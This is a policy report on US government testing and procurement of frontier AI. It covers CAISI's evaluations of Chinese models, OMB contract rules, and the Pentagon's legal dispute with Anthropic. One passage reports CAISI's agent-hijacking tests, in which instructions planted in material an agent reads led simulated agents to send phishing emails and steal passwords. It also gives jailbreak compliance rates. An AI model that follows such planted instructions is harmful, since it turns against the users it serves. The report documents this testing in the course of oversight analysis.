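The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. In the section on national security, it warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage that Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. It recommended that CAISI evaluate these risks together with frontier model developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House also called for NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruitment, and for CAISI to help industry prepare for AI incidents.

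The plan's most specific recommendation for CAISI was to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship.

The plan lists these proposals under "Recommended Policy Actions". They bind nobody outside the government, so no developer had to hand over a model because of them. Inside the government, a White House recommendation works more like an instruction, at least while the president's staff want the work done. NIST later wrote that the plan "directs" CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But no one could go to court to enforce a recommendation, and the words "as appropriate" let officials decide whether to publish.

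Bullock thought the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI's findings could prompt regulators to use their existing powers.

| Recommendation | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models with their developers | CAISI had agreements with five developers, but most of its findings are not public |
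| Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and party talking points | CAISI published results in September and December 2025, but none in its 2026 reports |
| Assess foreign models' security | CAISI covered security or safeguards in three of its five reports on Chinese models |
| Recruit AI researchers | The centre lost two directors and other staff |
| Help industry prepare for AI incidents | NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices in October 2026 |

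### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI released its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

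The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads during a user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

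Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates" and relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI".

NIST found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. That one comparison doesn't establish NIST's headline claim that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than comparable American ones. The 8% figure measures resistance to a widely known jailbreak. A determined attacker might do better, as the UK institute did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with its own jailbreak.

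CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Readers can't work out from this ratio how often either group of models did so.

### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

CAISI's next evaluation, published on 12 December, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked questions in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. In Spanish and Arabic, the model showed very little censorship. An American company testing only in English could therefore have missed most of the problem.

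CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The individual scores were more mixed. On CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5%, well above V3.1's 36.7% but below GPT-5's 65.6%. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges AISI had used in 2024, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On one mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1%, narrowly beating GPT-5's 91.8%.

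### Measuring China's lag in months

In 2026 CAISI began to express the gap in months. CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task is:

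p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then compares when American and Chinese models reached similar scores.

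The result depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It scored 14 to 17 points lower on three others, which covered hacking, abstract reasoning and converting software from one programming language to another. Outsiders can't check the software conversion test, PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only part of the test.

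There are still good reasons to trust CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's. Developers can't train on a test they have never seen, and CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. "About eight months" is a reasonable estimate, but a different mix of tests could change it by some months.

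CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model, on five of the seven benchmarks it compared, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The finding was awkward for the administration, which had boasted about American prices seven months earlier, so it is some evidence that CAISI's staff were reporting what they found.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, July 2026

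Two more evaluations came out in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time of its release. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

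GLM-5.2's safeguards gave uneven protection. It refused most requests that were openly about cybercrime, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, a big improvement on DeepSeek's record the year before.

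CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' own filters on, but added no filters to the Chinese models. That is a fair comparison for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it without adding protection. The comparison doesn't show how safe Z.ai's online service is, because CAISI did not test it. CAISI also notes that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

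The other evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and shortly before the company was due to release the weights. The timing was useful because a developer cannot take weights back once people have copied them.

In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting 41 exploit tasks, but it did not take full control of the target in any of them. The best American models took full control in about 20.

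The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro includes no results on censorship or party talking points, and neither do the two July reports. So before officials reportedly paused its reports in June, CAISI had already dropped the one subject that the Action Plan specifically asked it to publish on.

### What CAISI tested in American models

All five reports are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. The comparisons still give some evidence of CAISI's access to the American models. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with "system-level safeguards disabled". These safeguards are filters outside the model, such as a program that blocks dangerous answers. The refusals that the developers had trained into the models remained.

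| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 57% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 66% | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| Converting software (PortBench) | 80% | 61% | 78% | 42% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 90% | 87% | 81% | 75% |

The public versions of these models have the filters on, so ordinary users could not test the versions that CAISI did. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.

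The scores do not show whether CAISI tested the models before their release, what it told the companies, or whether the companies changed anything in response. The late 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave much more detail, including how well Claude's safeguards worked. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the public has seen only a small part of its work.

### The agreements of May 2026

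On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, they provide for testing before release and for "targeted research". Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that CAISI can assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities. The specific changes aren't public.

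These agreements did much to fulfill the plan's recommendation on frontier models. They brought in xAI, which developed the first model known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Like the 2024 agreements, they were voluntary.

Six days later the Commerce Department's web page about them was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that an error message had replaced it and that the link later redirected to CAISI's website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the page had described reviews for vulnerability to cyberattack and for military misuse. NIST had also sent the announcement as an email bulletin, so much of the wording survives.

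Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department gave no explanation. Deleting a web page does not end an agreement, and there is no sign that any of the companies withdrew.

### Two directors in four months

CAISI had about $10 million a year to test models from five American developers, follow China's progress and write guidance. It badly needed skilled staff, and the plan had called for recruiting them.

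Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration had declared it a supply chain risk.

Chris Fall replaced him but had left by late July. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Fall had resigned. He also cited reports that the White House had "ousted" both men, so it is unclear whether Fall left voluntarily. Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to direct NIST. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that he was still acting director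 in November and that other staff had also left.

The plan's recommendation on recruitment covered several agencies, and others may have carried it out better than CAISI did. At CAISI, the White House had dismissed the kind of researcher it had said the government should hire, and other researchers considering a job there would have noticed.

### The halt in publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed an executive order on advanced models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could continue testing and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI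 was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded to the Journal's questions about the pause by saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The officials were reportedly worried that people would misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to build exploits could help others do the same. But CAISI's reports on Chinese models mostly contained scores and general findings, which are much less useful to an attacker.

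Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He supported giving the NSA a role in testing, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings helped American researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing its results on Chinese propaganda, and whether it would test for propaganda in future. He requested an answer by 1 September.

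The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out after the pause began, so the pause was not total. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or lifted the pause for a few weeks. The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Reporting to the White House

By then CAISI had become CAISSI, following Trump's "super intelligence" order of 29 September. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day but still linked to an "AI Risk Management Framework". Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with a new list of tasks, whereas this one seems to have changed only the wording.

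A change in who supervises the centre could matter more. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, under a recent change, CAISSI officials were to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article does not name the office. It may be connected with the new Super Intelligence Force, but this is unconfirmed. The force's leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

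Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. Others think a small office that reports to people close to the president might get more attention and a bigger budget, and that its warnings might reach someone who can act on them.

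So far, there is more evidence for the critics' fears than for the benefits. Before the new arrangement, the White House had removed one director, and administration officials had reportedly stopped the centre's reports. The centre already had little legal independence, because no statute protects its director or its findings, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. The arrangement was only weeks old, so the benefits could still appear. They would be fairly easy to recognise, and the first would be a permanent director and funding of more than $10 million a year.

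## What must companies that sell AI to the government document?

CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, but an agency buying a model can require test results, or access to run its own tests, as a condition of the sale. The government needs no new law to do this. The seller accepts the terms by signing the contract, and the agency can end the contract if the seller breaks them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to put in their contracts with AI vendors. According to a footnote in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, the memorandum governs only agencies' own purchasing and creates no "rights or obligations for contractors". A vendor therefore takes on duties when it signs a contract containing the terms. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article,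 calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into working procedures.

### The statute behind the memoranda

In the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2023, Congress told OMB to develop "an initial means" of making AI contracts consistent with its guidance on how agencies use AI. The act does not deal specifically with frontier models.

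The act gave M-24-18 a legal basis apart from Biden's 2023 order, so the memorandum did not automatically lapse when Trump revoked that order. The act also defines "agency" broadly enough to include the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's order had left out. Finally, it meant that Trump's OMB had to write its own purchasing rules if it wanted to get rid of Biden's.

But the act left OMB a lot of freedom over the content. Trump's OMB did not ask vendors for red-team results in its memorandum, though it relied on the same provision that Biden's OMB had used to demand them.

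### What Biden's OMB asked for

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety, unless they had an extension or a waiver. M-24-18, dated 24 September 2024, then specified what agencies were to obtain from vendors so that they could meet these duties.

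The strictest terms on testing applied to what OMB called "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI. This meant a widely applicable model that an agency bought for general purposes and for use in more than one of its components, such as a chatbot for a whole department. Contracts for these products had to make the vendor document:

- its tests before deployment and any it ran afterwards;
- red-team results, including those of outside testers;
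- the steps it had taken to fix the problems that testing found.

The documents had to be detailed enough for officials to understand the technical basis for the conclusions and, where practicable, to reproduce the results. Vendors also had to document how they trained the model, including relevant information about its data, architecture and computing power.

OMB encouraged agencies to make these documents cover nine kinds of risk. Two were close to the dangers AISI was testing for: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and violations of information security. The others included false answers, privacy, copyright and bias. An agency could accept AISI's test documents as part of a vendor's evidence, which gave developers a commercial reason to let AISI test their models.

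For AI that affected rights or safety, vendors had to give agencies enough access and time to test the product in realistic conditions, or regularly supply detailed results from their own tests. Agencies had to use their own data for independent tests and, where practicable, keep that data from the vendor so that the vendor could not tune the product to the test. As far as practicable, contracts also had to require vendors to disclose serious incidents within 72 hours, or in a timely manner depending on severity.

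These were the most demanding testing terms that either administration wrote into its general purchasing rules, but they barely took effect. Most of M-24-18 applied to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, or from 23 March 2025 if the count starts from its date. OMB rescinded it 11 days later, on 3 April. New contracts for AI that affected rights or safety had to comply from December 2024, so a few vendors may have had to supply red-team results.

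### What Trump's OMB kept and dropped

OMB issued two replacements on 3 April 2025, as Trump had ordered in January. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced the separate rights and safety categories with one, "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things like civil rights, access to housing or credit, human life or critical infrastructure. According to National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause high-impact uses that don't meet minimum practices and publish any waivers with a justification. The category depends on what an agency does with a model, so a model that could help someone make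 a weapon is not high-impact if the agency uses it only to draft emails.

The other replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, kept most of the terms on agencies' own tests. Vendors must provide "the access and time necessary" for an independent evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing, but must then monitor it closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. These terms belong in AI contracts generally, where applicable, so they apply more broadly than the 2024 terms did. OMB also told agencies to test competing products, to the greatest extent practicable, before choosing one.

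M-25-22 has no requirement for red-team documentation, no list of risks for vendors to cover and no term on incident reports. OMB also narrowed the protection for agencies that disclose test results. Under the 2024 rules, contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product or what it found. Under the 2025 rules, they cannot stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's testing "internally", but they can apparently bar it from doing so publicly.

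M-25-22 also had a 180-day delay, until 30 September 2025. During that period, neither memorandum's testing terms applied to new solicitations unless an agency chose to apply them early.

### The neutrality order and M-26-04

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models that agencies buy. A model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

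The order left the details to OMB, which supplied them on 11 December in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. When an agency seeks bids for a large language model, it must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer built and tested the product;
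- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Of these, only the cards concern testing. OMB notes that they often include identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores, but it doesn't specify what they must contain. Many developers already publish such cards, so an agency may receive nothing that isn't already public.

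An agency can ask for more if it needs to. OMB's examples include the results of bias tests, the use of red-teaming to guard against biased answers, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulation. Officials should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Many agencies buy through resellers, and OMB accepts that what a reseller can provide depends on the developer's cooperation.

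M-26-04 has a clearer sanction than the earlier memoranda. OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

| What the vendor provides | 2024 rules (M-24-18) | Rules since December 2025 (M-25-22 and M-26-04) | Change |
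|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team results | Required for general-purpose generative AI | Information on red-teaming for bias, if the agency asks | Mostly dropped |
| Results of the vendor's other tests | Required for general-purpose generative AI | Whatever the cards contain; bias results if the agency asks; detailed results if the vendor tests on the agency's behalf | Narrowed |
| Coverage of weapons and information security | Encouraged | No such request | Dropped |
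| Model, system or data cards | No request by name, but vendors had to document training and evaluation | Agencies must request them | Added |
| Acceptable use policy | No such request | Agencies must request it | Added |
| Access for the agency's own tests | Required for AI that affects rights or safety, unless the vendor supplied results | Required more generally, unless the vendor does the testing | Kept and widened |
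| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours or a timely period, where practicable | A channel for complaints about biased or untruthful answers | Replaced by something narrower |

### Would an agency learn about a dangerous capability?

Suppose a developer's red team finds that its new model gives real help in making a nerve agent, and the developer then offers the model to the Department of Agriculture as an office assistant. Under the 2024 terms, the contract would have required the developer to document its red-team results, and OMB encouraged the department to ask about chemical weapons. Under M-25-22 alone, the department would test whether the assistant did its job and would probably never ask about chemical weapons. Under M-26-04, the department would learn of the finding if the developer had chosen to include it in a card.

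None of these memoranda would have required the developer to run the test, or stopped it from releasing the model to everyone else. In 2024 the department could have bought the assistant whatever the red-team results were, since OMB set no pass mark for them.

Purchasing rules tend to focus on accuracy, privacy and bias because problems with these would harm the agency's own work. A model that can help terrorists mostly endangers people outside the agency, and one department's refusal to buy it does little to reduce that danger. All of these memoranda also exclude national security systems, where buyers would have the most reason and expertise to ask about weapons. OMB only encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to those systems where practicable.

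There is little public evidence of compliance. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies under M-26-04, but OMB didn't require them to publish the documents they received from vendors or report how many vendors had provided any, although in 2024 it had asked for public documentation where feasible. Merve Hickok, writing for Lawfare two weeks after the deadline, criticised M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", ideally before extending them.

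### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, known as the Multiple Award Schedule. A clause in the Schedule can apply to many vendors at once. On 6 March 2026, five days before the deadline under M-26-04, GSA proposed a clause called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems".

The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to *GSA's New AI Clause* by the law firm Baker Botts. It would also have taken precedence over the vendor's commercial terms, so a developer could not have relied on its own usage policy to refuse a lawful use. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify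 that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it uses the supplier's model under standard terms it cannot negotiate.

GSA released the draft through the Schedule's own comment process, which is quicker than ordinary rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that after vendors protested, GSA postponed the clause to a later Schedule update and extended the comment period to 3 April.

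GSA published a milder version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence and replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models. Vendors could also leave trade secrets out of the documents they supply, and would get written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ended a contract for cause.

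The revised clause covers data protection, intellectual property and what Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) calls ethical AI development. It is therefore unlikely to yield information about dangerous capabilities, and the exception for trade secrets could let a vendor withhold details of its tests. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It is unclear whether GSA has finalised it since.

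### Why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic

The government used its purchasing power most forcefully in a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

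On 27 February 2026, after talks failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. The ban therefore affected companies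 that had no part in the dispute but used Claude in their own Pentagon contracts.

The government said it feared the software might fail when soldiers needed it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the court record, in which the department said it was alarmed after an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission. Officials said they were unsure whether the company would "cause their software to stop working".

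Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the objection more simply on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic's terms of service that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". His examples were battlefield management and weapons development, which cover much more than the two uses Anthropic says it refused.

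Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and was misusing a law meant for hostile suppliers.

Neither side based its case on a safety test result. The department cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, but it complained that the model was too restricted, while red teams usually check whether a model is too permissive. Anthropic also kept cooperating with government testers, and by May 2026, two months after the designation, it had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI. Under M-26-04, a civilian agency would have learned of Anthropic's limits from its acceptable use policy, but OMB did not tell agencies to reject vendors whose policies restrict lawful uses.

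### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
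| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the statute covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a supplier openly enforcing limits in its contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and she called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

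The outcome of the Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He decided that the company's motive didn't matter because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

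The evidence for an actual threat to operations was weaker than the ruling's language suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on the refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

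Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she did not read the statute as covering a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Her reading seems more natural, since the statute's other examples are mostly hostile acts. But Katsas also had a reasonable textual point, because Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one of the verbs.

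The California injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation, so Asianet Newsable's report that the injunction kept the ban lifted is wrong about that designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that contractors on defence programmes should still treat the order as an active requirement.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

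A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting a rehearing. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the Pentagon announced its decision first and found reasons afterwards, since the formal determination came four days after the announcement. They also warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if any that the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

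That warning also matters for testing. Government testers look for weak safeguards so that developers can strengthen them, often by training the model to refuse more requests. Under the majority's reading, such training could count as manipulation. The Pentagon would still have to show a risk to national security. That would be hard for a refusal to help with nerve agents, but easier for refusals that interfere with military hacking.

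The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank aligned with Trump had already filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The petition was still pending on 20 November.

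Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has assessed that figure. If the figure is even roughly right, losing access to Pentagon work was a far heavier sanction than the $10,000 fine for refusing to report under the Defense Production Act.

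## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test models with advanced hacking abilities before other outsiders get access. Developers can refuse, and much of the process is secret.

### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists, and an attacker who finds one first may be able to break into many computers.

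Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The company chose these partners itself, and another developer with a similar model could have released it to everyone.

The administration had favoured rapid development with few restrictions until CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement "a sharp change".

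Officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring. Tom's Hardware cites reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a later draft, from May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days.

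The White House called off a signing planned for 21 May. The date comes from *No Gate, Just Sharing*, a Tech Jacks Solutions compliance newsletter, which also mentions lobbying calls by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks that the White House had not confirmed. The newsletter describes the subsequent revision as a move towards a voluntary system, but BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the order Trump signed 12 days later: the government's access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials to be consulted. If BGR is right, the administration had dropped the mandatory version before the cancelled signing.

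### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the provisions on testing. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a testing process and design a framework for developers. They had to consult the White House and NIST, among others.

Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

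Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The order doesn't explicitly say who answers. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) takes this to be the NSA's director, which is the most natural reading.

Section 3(b)(ii) lets the developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The framework must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. Tech Times points out that 30 days is a maximum, not a waiting period.

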